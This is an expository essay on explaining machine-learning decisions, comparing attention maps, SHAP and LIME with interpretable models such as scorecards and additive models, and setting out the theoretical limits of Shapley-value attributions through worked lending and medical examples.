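Bhan and colleagues tested whether attention maps help people classify texts. Their 100 participants all worked at one data science consultancy. Each read 100 film texts with some words shaded blue, and pressed one of two keys to choose the class. The shading came from SHAP, LIME, a random generator or the classification token's last-layer attention. The classifiers were versions of DistilBERT, a six-layer compressed form of BERT that is tiny by current standards.

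One group judged whether reviews were positive or negative, and two smaller groups chose between film genres. The averages were:

| Task | Measure | Attention | SHAP | LIME | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Seconds | 10.52 | 10.74 | 10.83 | 11.21 |
| Sentiment | Correct | 96.1% | 95.4% | 96.4% | 95.2% |
| Genre, first pair | Seconds | 9.13 | 8.74 | 8.72 | 8.79 |
| Genre, first pair | Correct | 80.9% | 80.4% | 79.1% | 79.9% |
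| Genre, second pair | Seconds | 10.85 | 11.66 | 11.25 | 12.28 |
| Genre, second pair | Correct | 85.9% | 80.0% | 84.9% | 83.0% |

Attention shading saved 0.7 seconds over random shading on sentiment and 1.4 seconds on the second pair of genres, both statistically significant differences. On the first pair of genres, none of the methods was significantly faster than random shading, and attention was the slowest of the four. Bhan and colleagues conclude that attention performs about as well as SHAP and LIME, which is a fair reading of the table. This is a good result for a method that needs no extra runs of the model.

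The experiment by Bhan and colleagues is weaker evidence about explanations of decisions. It showed readers only texts that the classifier had labelled correctly, so it did not test whether the shading could reveal a mistake. Bhan and colleagues also set all negative SHAP and LIME values to zero to make them comparable with attention, which removed information about words that counted against the class. The measure also favours shading that leads readers quickly to the right label. If a classifier recognised horror films by the name of a studio, a faithful map would highlight that name and slow most readers down. A map that highlighted "blood" would score better, even if the classifier had ignored that word.

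### Radiologists and collapsed lungs

In *Attention-based Saliency Maps Improve Interpretability of Pneumothorax Classification*, Wollek, Graf and colleagues (2023) worked with specialists on identifying pneumothorax, which is air between the lung and the chest wall that can make the lung collapse. They trained a vision transformer on four public collections of chest X-rays and explained its predictions with gradient-weighted attention and Grad-CAM. Because the attention maps were weighted by gradients, the results provide little evidence about plain attention weights.

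Three radiologists, two of them still in training, read 160 X-rays, of which 110 showed a pneumothorax. They first saw the X-ray with the model's prediction and gave their own reading. Then they saw a saliency map as well, gave a second reading and rated the map's usefulness. The maps came from two methods, attention and Grad-CAM, which each supplied maps for 70 images and so received 210 ratings. The radiologists rated the attention maps useful in 99 cases (47%) and the Grad-CAM maps in 82 (39%).

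Most of this difference comes from images that the model got wrong. Where it was right, the radiologists found 58 of 120 attention maps and 55 of 120 Grad-CAM maps useful. Where it was wrong, they found 41 of 90 attention maps and 27 of 90 Grad-CAM maps useful. The researchers chose a set of images in which 43% of the predictions were wrong, so the overall gap would probably be smaller with a classifier that is wrong less often.

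A hospital should still want an advantage on wrong predictions, since those are the cases in which a map can prevent harm. Some maps highlighted a chest tube instead of the pneumothorax. Doctors insert these tubes to treat a pneumothorax, so relying on them is a shortcut that fails for untreated patients. The radiologists said afterwards that the maps had helped them see that the model relied on tubes. Grad-CAM maps revealed the same shortcut.

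Attention maps had only a slight effect on diagnosis. The radiologists recognised 86 of 135 pneumothorax cases with the maps, compared with 83 before seeing them. Grad-CAM brought no improvement. A difference of three readings is too small to establish a benefit, and Wollek and colleagues do not claim statistical significance. The radiologists' ratings of the maps also need careful interpretation. As a check, the study included maps drawn exactly over the true pneumothorax. Radiologists still rated these maps not useful in 26 of the 30 cases where the model had missed the condition. Wollek and colleagues suspect that the wrong prediction had biased the readers.

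In the study's deletion test, which did not depend on anyone's opinion, the researchers replaced the highest-ranked patches with patches from an image in which the model detected no sign of pneumothorax. On the collection used for the radiologists' study, the area under the confidence curve was 0.04 for attention and 0.12 for Grad-CAM, where lower is better. Results were similar on two other collections. This test is the study's best evidence for gradient-weighted attention. Wollek and colleagues attribute attention's better scores to its use of many layers, since Grad-CAM uses only one.

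### Filtering out weak attention

Rollout maps are often noisy, with faint highlights scattered over the background. Ayyar and colleagues argue that averaging the heads causes much of this, because heads with flat, uninformative weights dilute the strong ones. Their method multiplies the layers together separately for each head. It then computes the mean μ and the standard deviation σ of each head's values and applies a cut-off:

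keep a value if it is at least μ + Kσ, and otherwise set it to 0

The user chooses K, the number of standard deviations above the head's mean that a value must reach to be kept. If a head's values have a mean of 0.005 and a standard deviation of 0.004, setting K to 1 removes everything below 0.009. The remaining values are set to 1, and the final map is the sum of the heads, each weighted by its largest original value. This basic map is the same for every class. A second version first multiplies the attention weights by their gradients, which makes the map specific to a class.

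The filter uses no data about people, but the researchers compared its maps with human gaze. One test used 284 photographs of Mexican buildings and records of where people looked while identifying the architectural style. The average correlation between map and gaze was 0.39 for Grad-CAM, 0.41 for rollout, 0.45 with the filter, and 0.49 with the filter and gradients. This last, class-specific version also did best in the deletion test on these photographs, with an area of 0.28 against 0.35 for rollout, so here the map closest to human gaze was also the most faithful by that measure.

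On 1,000 everyday scenes from SALICON, a collection in which people had pointed with a mouse at what caught their eye, the correlation with human attention rose from 0.55 for rollout to 0.68 for the class-specific filter. In the deletion test, where lower is better, rollout scored 0.324 and the class-specific filter 0.321, so someone choosing between the two maps by eye would see a much larger improvement than the test measured. The best deletion score, 0.312, went to a newer form of relevance propagation, whose maps Ayyar and colleagues describe as harder to interpret because of their checkerboard pattern.

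## The case for models that can be read directly

SHAP values and attention maps both describe calculations that are too large for anyone to follow in full. Rudin asks why lenders, hospitals and courts should rely on such calculations at all when the stakes are high. Her alternative is a model simple enough for its own formula to serve as the explanation. Her argument against post-hoc explanations has five steps:

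1. If an explanation matched a model on every input, people could use the explanation and discard the model.
2. An organisation that still needs the black box therefore has an explanation that differs from it on some inputs.
3. On those inputs, the explanation is wrong.
4. Someone reading the explanation of a single decision cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones.
5. In a high-stakes decision, that person needs to know.

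Rudin gives the example of an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time. A loan officer reviewing one application doesn't know whether it is among the 10% for which the explanation is wrong.

The argument works best against explanations that are themselves small models, such as LIME's, because they make predictions that can turn out wrong. SHAP values make no predictions, but they can still mislead. The refused applicant's values, 20 points for debt and 30 for a late payment, are correct averages. If she reads them as a formula, though, she will expect her risk to fall from 60 to 40 once she clears her debts. The model would put it at 30, because she would lose all of the extra 20 points for having both problems, and SHAP counts only half of those under debt. If the lender approves anyone below 35, she would now get the loan, but she would see no reason in her explanation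 to reapply.

The fair complaint about SHAP is that it is incomplete. Rudin also makes this complaint, and would rename many explanations "summaries of predictions".

Rudin also warns that an imitation of a model can match the model's outputs while using different features. Her example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of COMPAS that included race, and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may depend on race only through the correlation of race with age and criminal history.

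Models with many inputs are also more prone to data-entry errors. COMPAS needs more than 130 inputs, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of forms will contain an error, which no explanation method can fix.

### Scorecards, curves and constraints

The simplest readable model is a points-based scorecard. Rudin gives a five-line example that predicts whether a released prisoner will be arrested within three years. A 20-year-old with two earlier arrests, neither for a local ordinance offence, gets one point for the arrests and one for being aged 18 to 24, for a total of two points and a risk of 73.1%. A 45-year-old with the same record gets one point for the arrests but loses one for being 40 or over, for a total of zero points and a risk of 26.9%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by about 2.7.

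People used to choose such points by hand. RiskSLIM, the algorithm behind this scorecard, searches whole numbers from −10 to 10 for the points that minimise

average prediction loss + λ × number of lines with non-zero points

where λ is the price of an extra line. A higher λ gives a shorter scorecard. The search is computationally hard, although Rudin reports that it takes minutes for a moderate number of features.

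The invented model that rejected the night-shift nurse is already a scorecard, because it adds a fixed amount for each feature. If its codes were translated, it would contain the line "applied at night: +0.15". A reviewer could remove that line before the bank scored anyone. A local explanation would show the line only to someone who opened a night applicant's file.

A scorecard treats everyone in an age band alike. A *generalised additive model* replaces the fixed points with a curve for each feature. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) gives the formula as

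y = β₀ + f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + … + fₙ(xₙ)

where β₀ is a starting value and each f turns one feature into an amount to add. In a classifier, y is usually the log-odds, which the software converts into a probability. Anyone can inspect the whole model as a set of graphs.

An *explainable boosting machine* learns these curves from small decision trees. It fits a tree to the first feature alone, then one to the second, and so on, correcting a little of the remaining error each time. After the last feature, it starts again with the first. *InterpretML* (2019), which describes software for the method, recommends 5,000 rounds for the best results. The sum of all the trees for one feature is that feature's curve.

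The method can also add terms for selected pairs of features. For the refused applicant, it could list 10 points for debt, 20 for the late payment and 20 for having both. SHAP divides the last 20 between the other two figures.

*Monotonic constraints*, a lighter measure, force a prediction to move in only one direction as a feature increases. For example, they can ensure that more debt never lowers the estimated risk. Without the constraint, a few borrowers who repaid very high debts could lead the model to estimate a lower risk at that level of debt. Boosting software can enforce the constraint by rejecting any split that breaks the order, but the model may still contain thousands of trees. Because the constraint builds in the experts' view, the model's agreement with them on that point is not evidence that they were right.

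### Where SHAP and readable models coincide

For an additive model, the dispute between Rudin and SHAP's supporters largely disappears. Suppose the software fills in absent features with values from the background data, ignoring what it knows about the applicant. Let μⱼ be the average of fⱼ over the background data. The prediction for a coalition C is then

v(C) = β₀ + sum of fⱼ(xⱼ) for features in C + sum of μⱼ for features outside C

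Adding feature i replaces μᵢ with fᵢ(xᵢ) and changes nothing else, so

v(C with i) − v(C) = fᵢ(xᵢ) − μᵢ

This difference is the same for every coalition. A SHAP value is a weighted average of these differences, with weights that sum to 1, and therefore

φ(i) = fᵢ(xᵢ) − μᵢ

In an additive model, a feature's SHAP value is its term minus that term's average. If one in ten applicants in the bank's background data applied at night, the night-time term averages 0.015. The nurse's SHAP value for the hour is then 0.15 − 0.015 = 0.135, and a daytime applicant's is −0.015. This holds on the scale on which the model adds its terms, even if the features are correlated, as long as the software ignores the correlations when it fills in feature values.

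The result also fits Rudin's first step. SHAP curves reproduce an additive model exactly, and people could have read that model without SHAP.

Other models contain interactions, which no sum of single-feature curves can express. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, work out what such a sum loses. They use partial dependence curves, which show a model's average prediction as one feature changes and the others vary as they do in the data. If the features are independent, the sum of these curves, each centred on zero, is the best additive summary of the model, and the variance it misses comes entirely from interactions. A bank that explains a black box with these curves therefore gives people no more information than a well-fitted additive model would, though the black box can still use the interactions to predict.

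The supposed maximum doesn't hold when features are dependent, as real features usually are. Selbæk and Hammer found that in 48% of their real-data comparisons involving other explanation methods, including SHAP, the explanation reproduced the model better than the supposed maximum.

### How much accuracy is lost on tables

Rudin denies that readable models have to be less accurate. On tabular data with meaningful features, she says, there is often no significant difference in accuracy once analysts have prepared the data well. Her best example is a 2018 contest run by FICO, the credit-scoring company, which asked entrants to build a black box and then explain it. Readable models did just as well, and an additive model built by a team that included Rudin won a prize.

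Her theoretical reason is that limited data usually leave many models almost equally accurate. If this set of models, which she calls a Rashomon set, is large and varied, it probably includes one simple enough to read. But two scorecards in the set may refuse different people for different reasons, so a readable scorecard's reasons aren't necessarily the right ones.

Recent comparisons give mixed results. Most use AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case, such as a defaulter, above a random negative one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. Selbæk and Hammer report AUCs of 0.917 for the black box and 0.900 for an additive model with smooth curves. Their classification datasets included three medical ones but none on loans, because they excluded a credit dataset made up mostly of yes-or-no columns.

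The gap was larger in Alcarva (2026), *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, a preprint later peer-reviewed and published in *Risks*. On 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792. The network would correctly rank a defaulter against a repayer in about six more pairs out of every hundred, which could matter a lot to a lender. But logistic regression fits a straight line to each numerical feature unless analysts transform it first. An additive model with curves might recover some of the loss, so the figures overstate the case against readable models in general.

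Neither the logistic regression nor the neural network in Alcarva's study was fair to the disadvantaged group. That group's approval rate was 67% of the comparison group's under the logistic regression and 58% under the neural network, even though both models excluded sensitive attributes. People can read every coefficient of a logistic regression and still miss this unfairness, because other features can act as proxies for the excluded attributes.

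Newer readable models narrow the performance gap with less readable ones. *XNNTab* (2025) describes a neural network for tabular data that uses features people can interpret. The network beat standard readable models on nearly all the datasets tested and tied with logistic regression on one. But it scored slightly below XGBoost, a popular gradient boosting program, on four of six datasets.

Billa, Orlandi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. On the 79 classification datasets, no method consistently outperformed the rest, and a dataset's properties did not reliably predict which method would perform best. They also cite a study by Kruschel and colleagues as strong evidence against a trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, though that study concentrated on additive models.

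On tabular data, using a readable model instead of a black box lowers AUC by anywhere from nothing to about six points. A bank can measure its own loss only by training both kinds of model on its own records. Rudin suggests requiring organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate the readable alternatives were. Her stronger proposal would forbid black boxes for certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable model performs equally well.

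### Text and images

Critics reply that scorecards don't help with a scan or a complaint letter, because a single pixel or word means little by itself. Rudin agrees that readability needs a different definition for images and text. She proposes networks that compare parts of an image with *prototypes*, which are typical parts of training images. To identify a bird, the network scores how closely its head, throat and feathers resemble those of known species, then adds up the weighted scores. She reports that these networks are about as accurate as the black boxes they were based on.

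The sum is readable, but a deep network still calculates each resemblance. A user can see that the network matched two throats but not whether it compared their colour, texture or lighting. Rudin makes a similar complaint about saliency maps, which show which parts of an image a network uses without showing how it uses them.

*Regulation of Language Models With Interpretability Will Likely Result In A Performance Trade-Off* (Kenny and Shah, 2024) applies a related design to text. Its classifier reads accident statements from a global insurance company and decides whether the insured driver is liable, partly liable or not liable. It must decide through eight concepts, such as whether the other driver took defensive action. Annotators marked these concepts in 2,000 statements.

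The system turns each sentence into a vector and compares it with the average vector of the sentences marked with each concept. A concept's score is the similarity of the closest-matching sentence in the statement. An industry expert decided beforehand whether each score counts for or against each outcome. Training can change how much a score counts, but not in which direction.

| Classifier | Insurance: correct | Insurance: right concept ranked first | Beer reviews: correct | Beer reviews: right concept ranked first |
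|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black box | 68.7% | – | 84.2% | – |
| Concepts, each sentence read separately | 60.8% | 45.9% | 77.4% | 44.3% |
| Concepts, full text read first, with attention | 64.5% | 17.3% | 85.1% | 20.4% |

Reading each sentence separately lowered performance by about eight percentage points on insurance and seven on beer reviews. A version that read the full text first recovered about half of the loss on insurance and beat the black box on beer reviews, but its concept scores matched the annotators' labels far less often. A claims handler could read that version's reasoning easily and be misled by it, because a high score for "insured driver liable" might come from a sentence about something else.

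Even the better concept scores need some allowance for disagreement between people. The two annotation companies agreed on only 61% of concepts, counting a match when one company's marked passage contained the other's. The study used BERT, and Kenny and Shah report no significant improvement from several similar models. The results support the critics on text, since the version with the more meaningful concepts was clearly less accurate. However, the study tested only one design, so it does not show that every readable text classifier must lose as much accuracy.

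### Validation instead of explanation

*The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, a review of arguments about clinical decision support, includes the view that a lack of alternatives may justify using a system that doesn't explain its outputs. A hospital that uses a classifier on those grounds needs a reason other than an explanation to trust it.

Marzyeh Ghassemi and colleagues argued in 2021 that explanations cannot provide this reason for a single patient. According to *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025), Ghassemi's group objects that users often can't judge whether an individual explanation makes sense, and so fall back on unwarranted intuition. The group sees more value in using explanations to study a system as a whole. Cinà and colleagues also discuss the argument that hospitals should judge clinical AI by trials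 of whether it works, since doctors already prescribe effective drugs that nobody fully understands.

Validation is a better test than a radiologist's approval of a heatmap, because it measures outcomes. But it can miss shortcuts that work equally well in the test data. Rudin describes a chest X-ray network that used the word "portable", which appeared on the images and identified the type of machine. Relying on that word would improve the network's score on similar images from the same hospitals, but could make it less accurate when a hospital bought new equipment. Validation therefore has to include data from other hospitals and later patients.

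Cinà and colleagues see no need to choose between validation and explanation. They want every tool to be thoroughly validated, and point out that an explanation could lead developers to discard an implausible model before an expensive trial. They also argue that Ghassemi's objection applies mainly to data such as images. A doctor cannot tell from a map that highlights a kidney whether the model recognised a kidney, but when an explanation names a patient's glucose level, the doctor at least knows what the input means.

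In a 2020 talk, Ghassemi cited an experiment in which people caught fewer obvious errors when they could see a model's formula, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*. She still wanted transparency for audits, and wanted doctors to know when a model was likely to be wrong.

People may also want more from a decision than accuracy. The trade publication HealthExec quotes Babic and colleagues, who favour interpretable models where it matters that the procedure and reasons are clear in advance. They would accept some loss of accuracy in exchange for procedural fairness. The nurse could still object to a rule that counts her working hours against her, even if a trial showed that the lender's model predicts well.

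## What a SHAP value does and does not tell about a decision

The nurse can object to such a rule only if she knows the lender's model contains it. Her SHAP value of 0.135 for the hour of application would show her this because the model is additive. But boosted trees also contain interactions, and real features are usually correlated. The value then depends on what the software substitutes for a feature it treats as absent, and people can easily mistake what it measures.

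### What stands in for an absent feature

The eight versions of SHAP that Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared differ only in how they fill in missing values. The main options are:

- A fixed baseline uses a chosen value, such as zero or the average, and assumes that this value is neutral.
- Marginal sampling uses the values of random people from the background data, whatever the software already knows about the applicant. It assumes that the model's response to the resulting mixtures is worth knowing.
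- Conditional sampling uses values typical of people who share the applicant's known features. It assumes that the data are rich enough to show what is typical.
- Counterfactual sampling uses values from real or generated cases with a chosen outcome, such as approval. It assumes that these are the right cases to compare her with.

Suppose the applicant is 22 and the software treats the length of her credit history as absent. A fixed baseline might fill in the average, 14 years. Marginal sampling will sometimes fill in the 30 years of a 55-year-old, which is impossible at her age. Conditional sampling draws on other 22-year-olds and fills in about three years.

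With a fixed baseline, a feature's SHAP value is zero if the applicant's real value equals the baseline, because swapping one for the other changes nothing. If the baseline for savings is zero, an applicant without savings would see no contribution from savings, even if the bank refused her because she had none.

The choice of comparison group can also change the main reason for a refusal. An additive model might add 10 points of risk for high debt and 8 for a late payment, and refuse an applicant who has both. If 60% of all applicants have high debt and 20% have a late payment, the average applicant gets 6 points for debt and 1.6 for late payments. The refused applicant's SHAP values are the differences from these averages, 4 for debt and 6.4 for the late payment. If she is instead compared with approved applicants, of whom perhaps 20% have high debt and 10% have a late payment, her values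 are 8 and 7.2. The main reason changes from the late payment to debt, although the model and the applicant are the same.

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional sampling but approximated it with marginal sampling, which is much easier to compute. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) report in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions* that people mainly use the marginal version, and that the SHAP library's KernelSHAP uses it. *Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (2022) reports that a later version of TreeSHAP does too. Sarpong and Commey point out that the two versions agree only when the features are independent.

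### A feature and its exact copy

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows the disagreement with a minimal example. A model has two inputs, x1 and x2, and returns x1. The inputs are always equal, and they are both 0 or both 1 with equal probability.

To make this concrete, suppose a model refuses everyone who applies at night and nobody else. Let x1 be 1 for a night application and x2 be 1 for a job in nursing, and suppose that in the bank's records the night applicants are exactly the nurses. For a nurse who applied at night, the coalition predictions are:

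| Known to the model | Marginal | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Night application | 1 | 1 |
| Nursing job | 0.5 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two columns differ only when the job alone is known. Marginal sampling then fills in the hour from a random applicant, so the prediction stays at 0.5. Conditional sampling fills it in from other nurses, all of whom applied at night, so the prediction rises to 1.

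In the marginal version, the hour adds 0.5 whether it comes first or second, and the job adds nothing, so their SHAP values are 0.5 and 0. In the conditional version, whichever feature comes first adds 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 0.25, even though the model never uses the job.

The correlation doesn't have to be perfect. If 90% of nurses and 10% of other people applied at night, the conditional values would be 0.3 for the hour and 0.2 for the job.

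Janzing and colleagues explain why this doesn't breach the dummy axiom, although it seems to. The axiom gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any coalition. It applies to the table of coalition predictions, and in the conditional column the job changes the prediction when it is added first. Shapley's theorem therefore holds in both columns, so a bank cannot use it to choose between them.

### True to the model or true to the data

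In many countries most nurses are women, so nursing can act as a proxy for sex, which lenders are usually not allowed to use. A refused nurse who sees a SHAP value of 0.25 for her occupation might accuse the bank of using it. Although the model refuses every nurse, the bank could truthfully answer that the model doesn't use occupation, and cite the marginal value of 0 as evidence.

Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, argue that the two versions suit different purposes. Marginal values are true to the model because they give credit only to features it uses. Conditional values are true to the data because they follow the correlations among features, and Chen and colleagues suggest using them to detect a model's hidden dependence on a sensitive feature that its developers left out. They add that ordinary correlation analysis can also detect this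 dependence. In the nurse's case, comparing refusal rates for nurses and other applicants would reveal it without SHAP values. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calculates both versions when checking models of US census data for unequal treatment.

Janzing and colleagues defend marginal sampling with a causal argument. They distinguish the facts about a person from the numbers entered into the program. The facts may influence each other in ways nobody fully understands, but only the entered numbers cause the output. The way to find an entry's effect is therefore to change it and leave the others distributed as they were, as marginal sampling does. Entering a different job for the nurse would not change the hour on her form, so the job should get no credit.

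Chen and colleagues tested the two versions on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. They trained a logistic regression to predict default and ranked each applicant's features by SHAP value. Then they set up to ten features to the average, one after another, and recorded how far the predicted log-odds of default fell. The log-odds fell much faster with the marginal ranking. But in a logistic regression, setting a feature to its average lowers the log-odds by exactly the feature's marginal SHAP value, so no other ranking could have done better at any step. The test is also an odd model of advice to applicants, because the features included age, which applicants cannot change.

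Chen and colleagues' second test used the activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of the genes and trained a sparse linear model, which tends to use one gene from a correlated group and leave out the rest. The conditional ranking found more of the 40 genes because it spread credit to genes the model had left out. That helps a biologist decide which genes to study next. A refused applicant instead wants to know about the model the bank used, and Chen and colleagues recommend marginal values for most such uses.

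Conditional values are also harder to calculate. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) notes that the conditional distribution is typically unknown and has to be approximated. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The many Shapley values for model explanation*, show that the results are highly sensitive to sparse data. In an extreme case, the software looks only for exact matches, and the applicant's income, age and debt each match no record except her own. Any one of them then identifies her and returns her full score, so SHAP would split the credit equally among them, regardless of how the model uses each one.

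SHAP values can also depend on which features the explanation includes. Chen and colleagues trained a linear model on four features to predict deaths in a US health survey of 25,535 people. They then added body mass index, which the model did not use, to the conditional explanation. It received credit and the four inputs lost some, although the model had not changed.

Critics of marginal sampling reply that it evaluates a model on inputs that never occur. In the nurse's example, a second model could use the job instead of the hour. It would make the same decision for every applicant in the bank's records, but its marginal values would be 0 for the hour and 0.5 for the job. The two models differ only for nurses who apply by day and other people who apply at night, and there are no such applicants. Günther and colleagues prove more generally that when two features always match, one can change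 a model's marginal SHAP values by altering its output for impossible combinations, without changing any real prediction. A lender could therefore shift attribution away from a sensitive column while still refusing the same people.

A third approach, *Causal Shapley Values* (2020), accounts for how the features causally influence each other. If working as a nurse leads people to apply at night, then changing the job also changes the hour, and each feature gets 0.25. If some third factor causes both, changing the job does not change the hour, and the values return to 0.5 and 0. The method needs a causal diagram, and a bank and a complainant might well disagree about which diagram is correct.

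Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, go further, arguing that Shapley values don't suit the purposes people propose for them, except in narrow settings where the number has a clear meaning. Chen and colleagues answer that having two versions is not a flaw if each suits its own purpose. That is a fair answer for an analyst who can choose between them, but it is less help to an applicant who receives a single list of numbers without being told which version the bank used. For a dispute over one refusal, the marginal version is the better choice because it shows what the bank's program did with the form, but a marginal value of zero does not rule out discrimination.

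### Why the number does not answer "what if?"

People who see a positive SHAP value for income tend to conclude that more income would raise the score. A model with a single feature shows why they may be wrong. With nothing known, the prediction is the average score, and with the feature known, it is the applicant's score. Therefore

φ = f(x) − average of f

This contains no information about what happens at any other particular income. Take two invented models that score applicants for approval, and background data with five equally common incomes:

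| Income | 20,000 | 30,000 | 40,000 | 50,000 | 60,000 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Model B | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.50 |

An applicant who earns 40,000 gets a SHAP value of +0.10 for income from both models. If the lender approves scores of 0.65 and above, raising her income to 50,000 would get her the loan under model A but lower her score under model B. A loan officer would find the +0.10 equally plausible for both models, because people expect income to count in an applicant's favour.

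A feature can also have a SHAP value of zero and still affect the score. Under model B, someone who earns 50,000 has exactly the average score, so income gets a SHAP value of 0. But a rise to 60,000 would cut the score from 0.50 to 0.30. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a published study of clinical trials in which researchers mistakenly inferred from Shapley values near zero that an eligibility criterion had no effect on patients' survival.

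### What the impossibility theorems prove

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the problem with models A and B is general. Their theorems cover every attribution method in which the values sum to the prediction minus the average and, in an additive model, each feature gets the value it would have on its own. SHAP and integrated gradients both meet these conditions.

The theorems assume that some of the background data lie outside the range of changes the person is asking about. If she asks about incomes between 38,000 and 42,000, one background applicant who earns 45,000 is normally enough. The theorems also assume that the model could come from a family that includes models that behave in any chosen way inside that range and follow straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models do not.

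Under these assumptions, for any attribution and any behaviour near the applicant, some model in the family has both. As in the table, such a model can be built by fixing the scores near the applicant, then adjusting those further away until the average gives the desired SHAP value.

No rule based on the attribution alone can reliably beat guessing. Suppose an adviser uses SHAP values to judge whether more income helps or harms. If her rule is right at least 80% of the time for every model in which more income helps, there will be models in which more income harms and her rule is right at most 20% of the time. She would do as well by ignoring the SHAP values and answering "helps" at random 80% of the time. The same limit applies to judging whether a model reacts at all to a watermark on an X-ray.

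This is a worst-case result, so it doesn't show that SHAP misleads people about most real models. It also doesn't rule out that knowledge of the model or its training could help. The theorem is narrower than Sarpong and Commey suggest when they describe it as proof that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements. If the change is small enough, the plain gradient at the applicant's own values gives the correct answer, but SHAP can still fail because its values also depend on people very different from her.

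Bilodeau and colleagues also show that the attribution can have the wrong sign in ordinary cases. One of their examples uses simple functions of the form axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn at random from a normal distribution. At x = 1, with suitable background data, the sign is wrong for between a quarter and half of these functions.

The other is an experiment on five tabular datasets, including one on credit approval, and three image datasets. It used ten neural networks per dataset and tested how well each method predicted two effects of changing a feature by up to 10% of its range: whether an increase would raise the output more than a decrease, and whether the output would react strongly. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular data, but every method was near chance on images.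 The networks were small and the experiment did not include boosted trees, so a bank cannot take an error rate for its own model from these results. But they do show that the failure isn't confined to models built as counterexamples.

Their remedy is to test the model directly. If an applicant wants to know what a salary of 45,000 would do, the lender can enter 45,000 and run the model again. Checking a whole range takes more runs. Suppose the output cannot change faster than the feature does, and the aim is to detect a 1% change in the output when the feature moves by up to 5%. By their formula, the chance of detecting it with n runs is 1 − 0.6ⁿ, or 92% with five runs. Testing ten features at once takes about 20,000 runs, which is feasible for an audit but slow for every refused applicant.

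### Features that decide the outcome and get no credit

Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) show in *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* that even exact Shapley values can give credit to an irrelevant feature, rank it above a relevant one, or give a relevant feature no credit. They use a logical definition of relevance, in which a feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one irreducible rule for the prediction. Such a rule is a set of the applicant's values that guarantees the prediction whatever the other features are, and every value in the set is needed for that guarantee.

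A small invented model has all of these faults at once. It grades applicants from 0 (safest) to 4, and the four types of applicant are equally common:

| | Salaried | Not salaried |
|---|---|---|
| Guarantor | 1 | 1 |
| No guarantor | 0 | 4 |

A salaried applicant with a guarantor receives a grade of 1. The guarantor alone ensures this grade, whatever her job. The average grade is 1.5. If the guarantor is added first, the grade falls from 1.5 to 1, and adding the job changes nothing. If the job is added first, the grade falls to 0.5, and adding the guarantor raises it to 1. The guarantor's two changes, −0.5 and +0.5, average to a SHAP value of 0. The job's changes, −1 and 0, average to −0.5. Marginal and conditional sampling give the same values here because the features are independent.

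SHAP values explain why the customer's grade is 0.5 below average, not what would happen if her circumstances changed. Relative to that average, having a guarantor raises the grade in some comparisons and lowers it in others, and these effects cancel to 0. But a customer who reads "job: −0.5, guarantor: 0" will probably conclude that her grade depends on her job, even though losing the job would not change her grade as long as she keeps the guarantor.

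This criticism proves only that such cases exist. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) extends the proof to yes-or-no functions with any number of inputs, but leaves the distribution of functions that produce the fault to future research. Without knowing that distribution, nobody can say how often a lender's explanations would have the fault.

### How much one explanation reveals about the model

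Günther and colleagues ask whether an explanation tells people anything about the rest of the model. They consider all the models that fit what the recipient already knows, such as that the model is a decision tree, and that would give her the same score. Then they keep only those that would also give her the same explanation. They call the explanation informative if the remaining set is less complex than the original one, and they measure complexity by how well a set's members could fit random labels.

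For decision trees of unlimited depth, SHAP values are never informative in this sense. An applicant's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its output for people who share at least one exact feature value with her, such as an income of precisely 40,000. A deep enough tree can give any output for someone who earns 40,001. The explanation still rules out some trees, but the remaining ones are as flexible as before.

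The result also holds for additive models whose curves come from deep trees. For one applicant, SHAP gives only one point on each curve, and if the curves can jump anywhere, that point does not determine the values next to it.

However, SHAP values are informative if the recipient knows that the model is simple, either a single tree of limited depth or a model that is constant on the cells of a known grid, provided that the complexity measure uses enough data points. A limit on depth restricts how many separate regions a tree can have, so she can infer something about people elsewhere from the average.

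Günther and colleagues conclude that current explanations are "meaningless" unless the developer vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. This conclusion is stronger than their theorems support. An uninformative SHAP value can still be a correct division of one applicant's score, and it can still reveal that the hour of application counted against the nurse. She cannot infer from it how the model treats her colleague who applied ten minutes earlier. Their definition of informativeness also counts any reduction in complexity, however small. Their result for shallow trees covers only single trees, whereas a boosted model adds up hundreds, so lenders cannot vouch for a model's simplicity just by pointing to the low depth of each tree.

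### How defenders of SHAP reply

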